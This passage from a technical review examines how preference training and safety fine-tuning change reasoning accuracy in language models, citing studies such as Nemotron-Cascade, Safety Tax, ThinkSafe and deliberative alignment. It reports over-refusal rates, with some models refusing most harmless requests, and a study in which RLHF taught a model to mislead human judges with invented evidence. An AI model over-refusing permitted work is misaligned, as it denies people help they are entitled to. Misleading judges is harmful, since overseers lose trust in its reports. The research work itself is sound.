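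However, LD-DPO worked best when it gave some weight to the tokens beyond the shorter response's length. The best α was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct. The extra text therefore carried some information about what raters wanted. On a chat benchmark, the useful text could be another example or a friendlier explanation rather than a missing reasoning step.

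A rater that prefers detail also doesn't necessarily prefer careful reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' model rater, for example, usually favoured correct solutions without backtracking. Preference training could therefore add explanation while removing checks, and neither change might be visible in the total length.

The added reasoning can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge, under time limits, answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training. People accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming tasks. The model had not become more accurate. On the reading questions, it had learned to support wrong answers with selective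 or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments.

Invented evidence can mislead anyone scoring steps, because it can look like a necessary step and the argument built on it can be coherent. If completeness scores rise after preference training, the evaluator should check a sample of steps against the source text or a reference solution, because the judge may be making the same mistake as the participants in Wen and colleagues' study.

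Scoring missing and redundant steps separately, before and after preference training, would show whether the training adds padding or useful detail. Padding would raise redundancy without changing completeness, while useful detail would raise completeness.

### Nemotron-Cascade: shorter traces and higher accuracy

When a model writes its reasoning in a separate trace, the reward model can score the answer alone, so a bias towards long answers need not produce long traces. Preference training shortened the traces of Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade models.

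Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen3 base models to imitate long reasoning traces. They then applied preference training, followed by reinforcement learning on instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering, one domain at a time. The preference stage used GRPO for about 800 steps, with the 72-billion-parameter reward model and no penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint. The table covers the 8-billion-parameter model that always writes a trace.

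| Stage | AIME 2025, % | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming), % | Arena-Hard (chat), % | IFEval (exact instructions), % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 71.6 | 56.7 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| Preference training | 75.1 | 67.3 | 89.9 | 45.5 |
| Instruction following | 72.3 | 65.9 | 86.3 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 80.2 | 68.1 | 84.0 | 84.7 |

The rise of 3.5 points on AIME 2025 is weak evidence by itself because the test is so small. The programming result is much stronger evidence, since LiveCodeBench v6 has 454 problems and all three models that Nvidia trained gained 9 to 11 points on it.

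Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to less verbosity and repetition. On LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter version that can work with or without a reasoning trace used far fewer reasoning tokens after preference training, and its accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems. Dropping redundant steps could explain this, but so could more traces finishing within the token limit. Small and medium-sized models trained only by imitation left 15–20% of their AIME attempts unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens. The published scores use a limit of 64,000, where fewer traces should run out. Still, if shorter traces let one more attempt in thirty reach the right answer, accuracy would rise by more than 3 points without any improvement in the steps.

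The reward model normally received only the final answer. But training stopped each output at 12,000 tokens, and if the trace was still unfinished, the reward model received the whole text. Its own training had included no unfinished traces, and it usually gave them low scores. The preference stage therefore discouraged long traces, whether their steps were padding or necessary, so its effect on length can't be attributed to people's preferences alone.

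Preference training on answers probably affected the traces too. For the version with two modes, Wang and colleagues tried preference training with traces, without them, and with an equal mix. The mix gave the best results on tests of mathematics, code and chat, even though the model wrote a trace in all three. Training on answers without traces had therefore helped the model when it did write one.

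#### The instruction-following stage

As a side effect, preference training lowered the model's score from 66.3% to 45.5% on IFEval, which checks whether a reply meets exact constraints, such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues say that some preference prompts resembled IFEval's, and that the reward model scored replies higher for qualities that can conflict with strict instructions.

The next stage fixed this. A program checked each reply against the constraints, and a reply that broke any of them got a reward of 0. A reply that met them all got 1 plus a score between 0 and 1 from the preference reward model. Without the preference score, a badly written summary could earn the full reward by staying under 300 words. In early experiments, a reward based on the constraints alone had made the model worse at chat.

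This stage shortened traces again. On LiveCodeBench, the two-mode version used a further 20% fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy fell by only about 0.5%. AIME 2025 accuracy fell by 2.8 points for the model in the table, but rose slightly for the two-mode version and for a larger, 14-billion-parameter model. The fall could be chance. Training with traces at this stage may also have contributed, since the two-mode version trained without them, but the larger model trained with them and still improved.

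Training on mathematics and code then made the traces longer again and raised accuracy on medium and hard programming problems, so the two alignment stages had not removed the model's ability to reason at length. The later gains don't show whether the earlier shortening removed useful steps, because this training could have restored them.

### Losses in Qwen3 and HyperCLOVA X THINK

Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained in a different order. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages for the largest models: training to imitate long traces, reasoning training, training to answer with or without a trace, and finally general reinforcement learning. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's scores when it writes a trace.

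| Benchmark | After reasoning training | After learning both modes | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| CounterFactQA (false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |

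Of the 2.4 points lost on AIME, 1.9 were lost when the model learned both modes through imitation training, before any preference reward. The last stage lowered the AIME score by only 0.5 points, which is far too little to distinguish from chance. The 1.5-point loss on LiveCodeBench is also small, equal to about four problems at most.

The last stage also combined preference training with other kinds of reward. It covered more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following, output format and tool use. Some rewards came from fixed rules, some from a model that compared the response with a reference answer, and some from a reward model trained on people's preferences. Yang and colleagues suspect that the wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skills, and they accepted this loss to make the model more versatile. But the model got much better at noticing false premises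 in a question, a kind of reasoning that contest mathematics doesn't test.

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (NAVER Cloud, 2025), a report on a Korean reasoning model, describes a similar "slight degradation" in reasoning when preference training followed reasoning training, but gives no figures. The reward model scored only the final response, so preference training did not directly optimize the reasoning trace.

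The KL penalty in the preference stage may explain part of the loss. It was fairly strong (a coefficient of 0.1) and penalized the model for moving away from the checkpoint made by imitation training. That checkpoint came before the reasoning training, so the penalty would have pulled the model back towards the way it reasoned before it improved. The developers don't offer this explanation, and they didn't compare different reference checkpoints. They solved the problem by mixing examples with preference rewards and examples with correctness rewards in every batch, which they say preserved the gains from both.

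### Reward models that are right for the wrong reasons

A poor reward model may also cause a language model to lose reasoning ability. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing the better of two responses. In its example, a user is upset about a failed presentation and gets one kind response and one clinical response. The reward model correctly chooses the kind response, but only because it has bullet points. A language model trained with that reward model could learn to write bullet points instead of being kind.

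To measure how often a judge model picks the better response for the wrong reasons, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each choice, then check whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference. On one benchmark, RRM-32B chose the better response 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had the wrong reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose in both runs, but the copy trained with RRM-32B became much worse on the benchmarks, while the other improved.

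Lai and colleagues then trained judges in two ways. The standard method rewarded a judge for choosing the right response, while their own method, R-Align, gave the reward only if the judge's explanation also matched the reference. They used these judges, and the original models, to train Qwen3-8B with PPO.

| Judge used in training | AIME 2025, % | LiveCodeBench, % | WildBench (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
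| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 67.6 | 50.8 | 72.8 |
| 8B, original | 64.8 | 48.8 | 79.4 |
| 8B, trained on choices | 58.3 | 47.4 | 84.3 |
| 8B, trained on choices and reasons | 64.2 | 51.5 | 89.2 |
| 14B, original | 64.1 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
| 14B, trained on choices | 64.8 | 50.1 | 88.1 |
| 14B, trained on choices and reasons | 67.2 | 49.4 | 92.6 |

The judge trained only on choices caused the largest loss, 9.3 points on AIME 2025, and checking its reasons as well recovered 5.9 of those points. But the original 8B judge, with no extra training, did about as well on that test as the R-Align version, so at this size checking reasons mostly prevented damage that ordinary judge training would have caused. The 14B results are more favourable to R-Align on AIME, though its judge gave the lowest of the three scores on LiveCodeBench. All six judges left the model below its original AIME 2025 score, and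 most of the differences are too small to trust.

R-Align checks the judge's explanation of its choice, not the reasoning trace of the model being trained. Lai and colleagues measured the trained model's accuracy, so their results don't show whether a bad judge led it to skip steps, add irrelevant ones or make more mistakes in its reasoning. Their limit on response length also didn't apply to the trace, so training could have made it longer or shorter.

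### Why the results differ

| Model | When preference training came | What the preference reward scored | Hard reasoning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | After imitation, before reasoning training | The final answer, or everything if the trace was unfinished | Better |
| Qwen3-32B | After reasoning training and learning both modes | Responses to many kinds of task, alongside other rewards | Slightly worse |
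| HyperCLOVA X THINK | After reasoning training, then mixed with it | The final answer | Slightly worse, then preserved by mixing |
| Qwen3-8B in *R-Align* | On a finished reasoning model | Whether the response beat another model's | Worse in most runs |

Nvidia and NAVER both hid the trace from the reward model, though Nvidia didn't hide unfinished traces. They got opposite results, so hiding the trace doesn't explain the difference.

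The order of the training stages fits these results better. Nvidia's model improved when preference training came before reasoning training, while its traces were still long and repetitive and there was plenty to cut. The other models had already been trained to reason better, so a later stage could do more damage. Wang and colleagues first put preference training after mathematics and code. They moved it earlier because mathematics training then started from a more accurate model and needed fewer training steps.

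NAVER found that preference training can come late without a loss if correctness rewards continue alongside it. DeepSeek-R1's last stage also mixed the two. The preference rewards could still have caused some damage that went unnoticed because the correctness rewards repaired it during training.

The choice of prompts may also matter. Nvidia removed mathematics and competitive programming from its preference stage because a reward model judges those answers less reliably than a program does. In an early experiment that left the mathematics prompts in, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 2 points lower. This is the most direct test of the question in any of these reports, but a difference of 2 points could easily be chance.

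Studies by two separate groups suggest that the quality of the reward model affects the results of preference training. Training with Nvidia's largest reward model led to better mathematics performance than training with its smallest, and Lai and colleagues saw the worst loss with a reward model trained only to make the right choice. In both studies, the weaker reward model still scored well on standard tests, so a developer who checks only those tests could miss the risk.

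The effect of the token limit is the hardest to separate from the effect of preferences. Nvidia's training stage penalized traces that did not finish within 12,000 tokens, and it made traces both shorter and more accurate. Repeating the stage with a much higher limit would show how much of the shortening came from the limit. Repeating it with random rewards for finished answers, but the same penalty for unfinished ones, would show how much of the accuracy gain required a reward model. In both runs, the evaluator would have to score the steps in finished traces to tell whether the model had stopped repeating itself or had started leaving things out.

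## Safety fine-tuning and the loss of reasoning

Reasoning training can weaken the refusals a model learned earlier, and developers use safety fine-tuning to restore them. In one experiment, safety fine-tuning halved the model's accuracy on mathematics and science questions, while in others it hardly reduced accuracy. Nearly all the evidence comes from measuring answer accuracy rather than scoring the reasoning steps.

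### The Safety Tax experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the loss its name. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct to imitate long reasoning traces. They trained two copies to respond safely to 1,000 harmful requests, making five passes through the examples and allowing all the weights to change.

One of the two copies learned from DirectRefusal, a set Huang and colleagues built in which every response has a short, fixed trace stating a decision not to answer, followed by a refusal. The other learned from a sample of SafeChain, a collection of safe responses with long traces by a DeepSeek-R1 model. The table gives accuracy on three tests and the share of 1,000 new harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

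| Model | AIME 2024, % | GPQA (science), % | MATH500, % | Average, % | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after short traces | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after long traces | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Training on short traces almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, to below that of the original Qwen model. Training on long traces removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points.

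AIME makes up a third of the average but has only 30 problems. After training on long traces, the model solved 9 of them instead of 12, a difference that could easily be chance. It also solved 21 fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems, which is better evidence of a small but real loss. The copy trained on short traces solved 214 fewer MATH500 problems, so short traces clearly did damage.

Huang and colleagues measured accuracy but not reasoning steps, so the damaged model's traces could have been short and incomplete or long and wrong. A refusal would also have counted as a wrong answer. The experiment had no control run on harmless examples, so the safety content may not have caused all of the loss.

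### Reports of little or no loss

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the source of the long traces, came to the opposite conclusion. It reports that training two reasoning models on the dataset made them safer and preserved their performance on six reasoning benchmarks.

Retests have given mixed results. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) and *ThinkSafe* both used the full set of 40,000 examples on three of the same small models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's traces. The table shows average accuracy before and after safety fine-tuning. The two studies used slightly different tests, so only the changes are comparable.

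| Distilled R1 model | In and colleagues, limit of 4,000–16,000 tokens | *ThinkSafe*, limit of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 36.1 → 35.1 | 53.8 → 53.5 |
| 7B | 72.6 → 62.0 | 69.2 → 69.3 |
| 8B | 58.1 → 56.7 | 67.7 → 64.1 |

The 7B model lost 10.6 points in one study and nothing in the other. The studies' different token limits may explain the gap. On AIME, the model's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 16.7% with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but only from 49.6% to 49.2% with the higher limit. If training on SafeChain's long traces made the model write longer responses, more of its attempts would have reached the 8,000-token limit before giving an answer. Comparing trace lengths before and after training would show whether this happened.

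*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) found a larger loss of about 20% on two mathematics tests, even with extra reasoning examples mixed into the SafeChain data. The original claim therefore holds only for some models under some conditions.

Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMATH*, go further and report that a safety method improved mathematics on all five models they tried. Their method adds vectors to the model's internal activations while it writes an answer and leaves the weights unchanged, so it isn't fine-tuning. They made the safety vector by feeding the model safe and harmful answers to the same questions and taking the main direction in which its activations differed. They made a second vector in the same way from right and wrong answers to mathematics problems.

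Basu and colleagues tested the models on about 1,900 school problems that a language model had rewritten to involve violence, fraud or other harmful material, without changing the arithmetic. The safety vector alone raised accuracy from 84.9% to 88.0% for one 8-billion-parameter model. For Qwen3-4B, the gain was 0.05 points, or one problem. Both vectors together added between 1.3 and 7.9 points, but the researchers had tuned the vectors' strengths for the best results, which probably inflates these figures.

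Basu and colleagues found that, after the change, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers depended more on the numbers in the question and less on the harmful words. A model that is less distracted by an alarming story will do better on these problems, but this doesn't mean that safety training improves ordinary reasoning. They scored individual steps for harmful content, not for completeness or relevance.

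### Why accuracy falls

DirectRefusal and SafeChain differ in the length, wording and source of their traces, so Huang and colleagues' main experiment can't show why one damaged reasoning more than the other. The three main explanations are that the model copies the short traces, that the examples are too unlike the model's own writing, and that the training overwrites its reasoning skills.

#### Copying short traces

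A model fine-tuned on 1,000 one-line reasoning traces may start writing one-line traces for mathematics too, which would reduce performance most on competition problems that need many steps.

An experiment in *ThinkSafe* gives this explanation some support. Qwen3-4B generated its own training responses, with a full reasoning trace for both refusals and answers to harmless prompts. Training on these raised its average accuracy from 74.5% to 77.2%. When the researchers removed the traces from only the refusals and retrained the original model, its accuracy fell to 57.8%, so the way a model learns to refuse can make it worse at mathematics.

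The effect was much smaller for other models, at 3.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model and 2 points for Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupted the model's usual behavior, but they say their experiment doesn't isolate this cause. They report only accuracy for this comparison, so it's unclear whether the model also stopped writing traces for mathematics.

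Training on short traces can do little harm. In the same study, training Qwen3-4B on DirectRefusal's one-line traces lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. That run used 1,000 examples, while the experiment with missing traces used up to 40,000 prompts and up to 24 times as much training. The amount of training may matter more than whether the traces are short or missing.

#### Imitating another writer

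Huang and colleagues also trained two other 32-billion-parameter models and tested them on GPQA's 198 science questions.

| Model | Accuracy before, % | After short traces, % | After long traces, % | Harmful answers: before → short, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-32B | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.7 → 6.3, 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.5 → 1.2, 30.5 |

After training on the long SafeChain traces, DeepSeek-32B got only two fewer questions right. It had learned to reason by imitating R1, and a related model wrote the traces, so Huang and colleagues suggest that familiar examples do less damage. But DeepSeek-32B also gained little safety, so the training may simply have changed it less. LIMO-32B lost 8 points after training on the same traces and became no safer, so reasoning can decline without any gain in safety.

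*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tested the idea by training s1.1-7B on three sets of safety examples and comparing the results with training on versions the model had rewritten in its own words. Before safety training, the model's average accuracy was 57.8%, and it responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Safety examples | Accuracy: original → rewritten, % | Safe responses: original → rewritten, % |
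|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 → 48.7 | 99.5 → 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 → 44.1 | 98.4 → 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 → 42.3 | 98.4 → 98.4 |

The loss of reasoning also grew as the model's outputs moved further from the original model's. This fits the explanation, but rewriting a one-line trace could also make it longer, and a trained model's outputs would drift under any of the three explanations.

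Some of the scores suggest that the model often failed to give a usable answer. After training on the original R1-ACT examples, it scored 24.7% on GPQA and 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question. Guessing would score about 25% and about 10%, respectively. The MMLU-Pro score is so far below guessing that it suggests missing or unreadable answers, perhaps because traces hit the 5,000-token limit. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Part of this "safety tax" may therefore come from failures to finish or format answers.

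*ThinkSafe* paired models of similar size and trained each on the other's safety examples. Both models in each pair lost reasoning accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model. Because that R1 model was weaker at reasoning, Qwen3 may have picked up its mistakes as well as its style, but this can't explain why the R1 model also got worse after training on traces from the stronger Qwen3.

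Yet training on unfamiliar text doesn't always reduce accuracy. The STAR-1 examples were much harder for Qwen3-1.7B to predict (a perplexity of 7.35) than its own (1.55), but training on STAR-1 barely changed the model's accuracy, which went from 64.9% to 65.0%.

#### Overwriting reasoning skills

The third explanation is that fine-tuning changes weights the model needs for reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this by keeping the DirectRefusal examples and changing only the training method.

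They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If *W* is a *d* × *k* matrix, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*. The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and α sets the correction's strength. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning can adjust 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 1 adjusts 8,000.

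Three distilled R1 models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, became about as safe with rank-1 LoRA as with full fine-tuning. LoRA kept their accuracy in mathematics, science and programming close to the original, with slight losses in a few cases, while full fine-tuning lowered it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the models after every pass through the training data, so they could compare versions that were equally safe. This rules out the possibility that LoRA preserved more accuracy only because it improved safety less.

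This is the best evidence for any of the three explanations, because both methods used the same short traces in the same unfamiliar style. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusing depends on only a few directions in a network, while full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model changed the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions in most layers. The unnecessary changes would then interfere with reasoning. But LoRA may also have helped the model limit its short traces to harmful requests, so the result doesn't show whether full fine-tuning erased a reasoning skill or only led the model to write short traces for other requests too.

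A comparison of two other studies suggests the same conclusion. Full fine-tuning on the R1-ACT examples in the earlier table, which came from In and colleagues, lowered s1.1-7B's score by 36.7 points. When In and colleagues used LoRA with a very similar dataset, s1.1-14B lost only 1.1 points and s1.1-3B gained 1.9.

LoRA doesn't always prevent the loss of reasoning. The 20% fall in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* happened with LoRA, as did Qwen3-4B's fall to 57.8% when its refusals had no reasoning traces. How much the weights change seems to affect how much damage is possible, but the training examples still matter.

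#### How to tell the explanations apart

All these results are accuracy scores. They don't include the lengths of mathematics traces before and after safety training, or scores for completeness or relevance, although the explanations predict different traces.

| Explanation | Mathematics traces after training | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Copying short traces | Much shorter, with steps missing | Start the trace with the original model's first few steps. Accuracy should recover. |
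| Imitating another writer | Different in style, with or without missing steps | Rewrite the safety examples in the model's style but keep their length. The loss should shrink. |
| Overwriting skills | About as long as before, with more wrong steps | Start the trace with the original model's first few steps. Accuracy should recover only a little. |
| Refusing the problem | A refusal | Count refusals separately. The loss should disappear among answered problems. |

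The last row is the easiest to check. When In and colleagues tested DirectRefusal, it made the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model refuse 72.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, but lowered its average reasoning accuracy by only 0.7 points. So heavy over-refusal doesn't always spread to mathematics, but it could still have done so in Huang and colleagues' models. Repeating their experiment would take little work, because they published both datasets and each training run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 processors.

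### Ways to limit the loss

#### Safety traces the model writes itself

*ThinkSafe*'s method is to make the model its own teacher:

1. Put an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse.
2. Record the trace and refusal it writes.
3. Have it answer harmless requests normally.
4. Discard any response that a separate safety classifier rejects.
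5. Train the model on the rest, without the added instruction.

The instruction is essential. In a version without it, the researchers kept a request only if the model gave five safe responses in a row. This filter mostly selected requests the model already handled well, and Qwen3-8B did not become safer.

The researchers also give a mathematical reason for using the model's own answers to harmless requests. If a share *a* of those answers passes the classifier, the average accuracy of the passing answers is within 1 − *a* of the average for all of them. For Qwen3-4B, 99.4% passed, so filtering could change accuracy on those requests by at most 0.6 percentage points. This limit applies only to the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn them perfectly or keep its skills on other problems.

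The table compares the method with three other datasets, all with LoRA. Accuracy is the average of four tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B: accuracy, % | Harmful answers, % | Over-refusal, % | R1 8B: accuracy, % | Harmful answers, % | Over-refusal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 38.2 | 0.8 | 67.7 | 52.3 | 0.4 |
| DirectRefusal | 74.3 | 33.1 | 32.0 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 50.0 |
| SafeChain | 73.9 | 43.7 | 2.0 | 64.1 | 44.5 | 1.6 |
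| STAR-1 | 74.6 | 33.7 | 6.8 | 64.5 | 21.3 | 12.0 |
| *ThinkSafe* | 77.2 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 67.6 | 27.1 | 1.6 |

ThinkSafe preserved accuracy on both models and caused little over-refusal, though STAR-1 made the R1 model safer than ThinkSafe did. ThinkSafe also kept accuracy within half a point of the original on Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. For Qwen3-0.6B, generating the examples took 27 minutes and training took 2.6 hours on two H100 processors. The method needs a model that can already recognize harmful requests, so it may not work on a base model with no safety training. The researchers haven't tested it with full fine-tuning, so part of the result may come from the safety of LoRA itself.

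#### Rewriting existing examples

When safe responses already exist, the model can rewrite them instead. In distribution-grounded refinement, it rewrites the trace and the answer separately. The researchers keep the original if the new version is longer than 5,000 tokens or contains phrases that comment on the task.

As the earlier table shows, this recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 points that s1.1-7B lost on DirectRefusal, but only 3.4 of the 17.1 it lost on STAR-1. The rewritten DirectRefusal examples also gave slightly less protection. On one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the share of safe responses fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. Even with rewritten examples, all three versions of the model were at least 9 points less accurate than before safety training.

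The same study found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. A run with 1,000 examples and five passes may therefore continue long after the model has learned to refuse, so stopping earlier could be the easiest remedy.

#### A fixed order of steps

In et al. think reasoning models comply with harmful requests because their traces go straight from understanding a problem to solving it. Their method, R1-ALT, adds a harm assessment between the two. The model restates the request, says in one sentence whether it is harmful and why, and then either solves the problem or stops. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, the model should note that the user wants to stop a program, judge this harmless, and answer the question.

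The researchers built 1,000 examples from 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Each example begins with the opening sentence of an R1 trace, followed by an assessment written by GPT-4o. The trace then ends with a fixed sentence if the request is harmful, or continues with the rest of R1's trace if it is harmless. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took about an hour on one A6000 processor.

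The comparison below includes STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples in which a larger model reasons from written safety policies. A language model chose these as the best examples from a larger pool.

| Distilled R1 model | Accuracy: before → R1-ALT, STAR-1, % | Harmful answers: before → R1-ALT, STAR-1, % | Over-refusal: before → R1-ALT, STAR-1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 36.1 → 36.3, 40.0 | 69.8 → 4.5, 18.8 | 2.0 → 69.6, 64.0 |
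| 7B | 72.6 → 69.5, 71.2 | 82.2 → 14.3, 21.3 | 0.0 → 31.6, 30.0 |
| 8B | 58.1 → 59.8, 56.0 | 83.5 → 4.8, 17.6 | 0.4 → 14.0, 21.2 |
| 14B | 74.4 → 74.6, 74.8 | 78.8 → 6.4, 19.1 | 0.8 → 20.8, 10.4 |
| 32B | 76.0 → 78.0, 79.5 | 82.5 → 3.7, 22.6 | 0.0 → 11.2, 9.6 |

Both datasets mostly preserved accuracy, and their main drawback was over-refusal. With 3,000 examples instead of 1,000, R1-ALT's over-refusal fell to 2.4% on the 7B and 8B models, and accuracy changed by about a point. Both models refused over 84% of harmless requests when the training data had no harmless examples, but gave harmful answers to over 73% of harmful requests when it had 500.

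In and colleagues argue that the first step protects reasoning because R1's traces normally start by restating the problem. Their evidence is weak. Without that step, average accuracy fell by 3.5 points on the 8B model but rose by 1 point on the 7B model, and each figure comes from a single run.

The safety assessment could also make ordinary reasoning less relevant. If a model applies the pattern to Mia's problem, it will explain why a question about pens is harmless before working out her change. That explanation doesn't help solve the problem, so it would lower a relevance score even if the answer and all the other steps were the same.

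#### Harmless requests with alarming words

Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest in *DESHORTCUT-ALIGN* (2026) that safety training damages models partly because it teaches them to refuse for superficial reasons. A model may react to a word such as "exploit", or to the formatting markers around a user's message, rather than to what the user wants.

The researchers mask each word of a harmful request and measure how much the probability of refusal changes, which identifies the words that most influence refusal. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests containing those words, and DeepSeek-R1 writes helpful replies. The model trains on these requests and replies alongside the harmful requests. It also learns to give safe responses when the formatting markers are hidden. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, with over-refusal in brackets.

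| Model | Before | Imitation: ordinary → DeShortcut-Align | GRPO: ordinary → DeShortcut-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 7B | 67.7 (2%) | 62.1 (49%) → 62.8 (34%) | 63.9 (74%) → 65.8 (31%) |
| R1 14B | 74.8 (3%) | 67.5 (45%) → 70.3 (23%) | 73.9 (42%) → 76.6 (20%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.8 (12%) | 75.9 (43%) → 78.0 (28%) | 77.7 (34%) → 78.5 (19%) |

The method reduced over-refusal in every comparison and recovered between 0.7 and 2.8 points of accuracy. Only the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO ended up above its starting accuracy, and that gain comes almost entirely from one of the four tests, general knowledge, where its score rose from 67.65 to 74.40. Qwen3-4B has the same 74.40 score, so the figure may be a copying error.

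The harmless requests seem to matter for reasoning as well as refusals. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy after GRPO was 63.0% instead of 65.8%, and its over-refusal was 70% instead of 31%.

Liu and colleagues also tested RealSafe-R1, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered safety traces from an existing reasoning model. It resisted 93.7% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 86.7% for STAR-1 and 97.7% for DeShortcut-Align with GRPO. This comparison covers only safety, so it doesn't show whether RealSafe-R1 kept its ability to reason.

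#### Reinforcement learning instead of imitation

Liu and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO preserved more accuracy than ordinary imitation on all three models. *Beyond SFT* (2025) similarly found that imitation made reasoning worse, while reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on responses it writes itself, as ThinkSafe does.

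*Beyond SFT* also examines how models reflect during a reasoning trace and how uncertain they are about each next token. It describes the reasoning after reinforcement learning as safer and more controlled. These measurements assess the trace more directly than accuracy does, but a controlled trace can still leave out a necessary step.

In *ThinkSafe*'s comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, reinforcement learning with GRPO took 21.3 hours, about seven times as long as having the model generate its own examples and then training on them. GRPO raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 45.7%, while training on the self-generated examples lowered it to 44.0% but made the model safer. Adding a penalty to that training for departing from the original model's answers to harmless requests brought accuracy to 45.5%, made the model safer still, and kept the total time below three and a half hours.

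## Training models to reason about safety rules

Some alignment training adds steps to a model's reasoning trace by teaching it to recall written safety rules and compare the request with them before it answers or refuses. Such a step is relevant if the request raises a real safety question and the step helps settle it. Several of the studies below examine the traces themselves, but mostly for requests that are harmful or only look harmful.

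### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Give it a request together with the safety rules for that type of request. It writes a trace that refers to the rules, then an answer.
3. Have a reward model that can read the rules score these examples, and discard the poor ones.
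4. Delete the rules from the prompts and train the model to reproduce the traces and answers.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

Step 4 deletes the rules from the prompts, so the model has to learn their content to reproduce the traces. It can then recall the rules without a long prompt. No human writes or labels the traces or answers.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless requests. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) say that step 4 gives the model a strong tendency to reason about safety and that step 5 refines this reasoning. They conclude that the method trains models to be "right for the right reasons". The comparison with other models can't establish this, because it scores the models' answers rather than their reasoning, and the models differ in many ways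 besides this training.

### Whether the steps affect the decision

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. It used 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones from tests of over-refusal. A vote among four safety classifiers determined whether each answer counted as a refusal.

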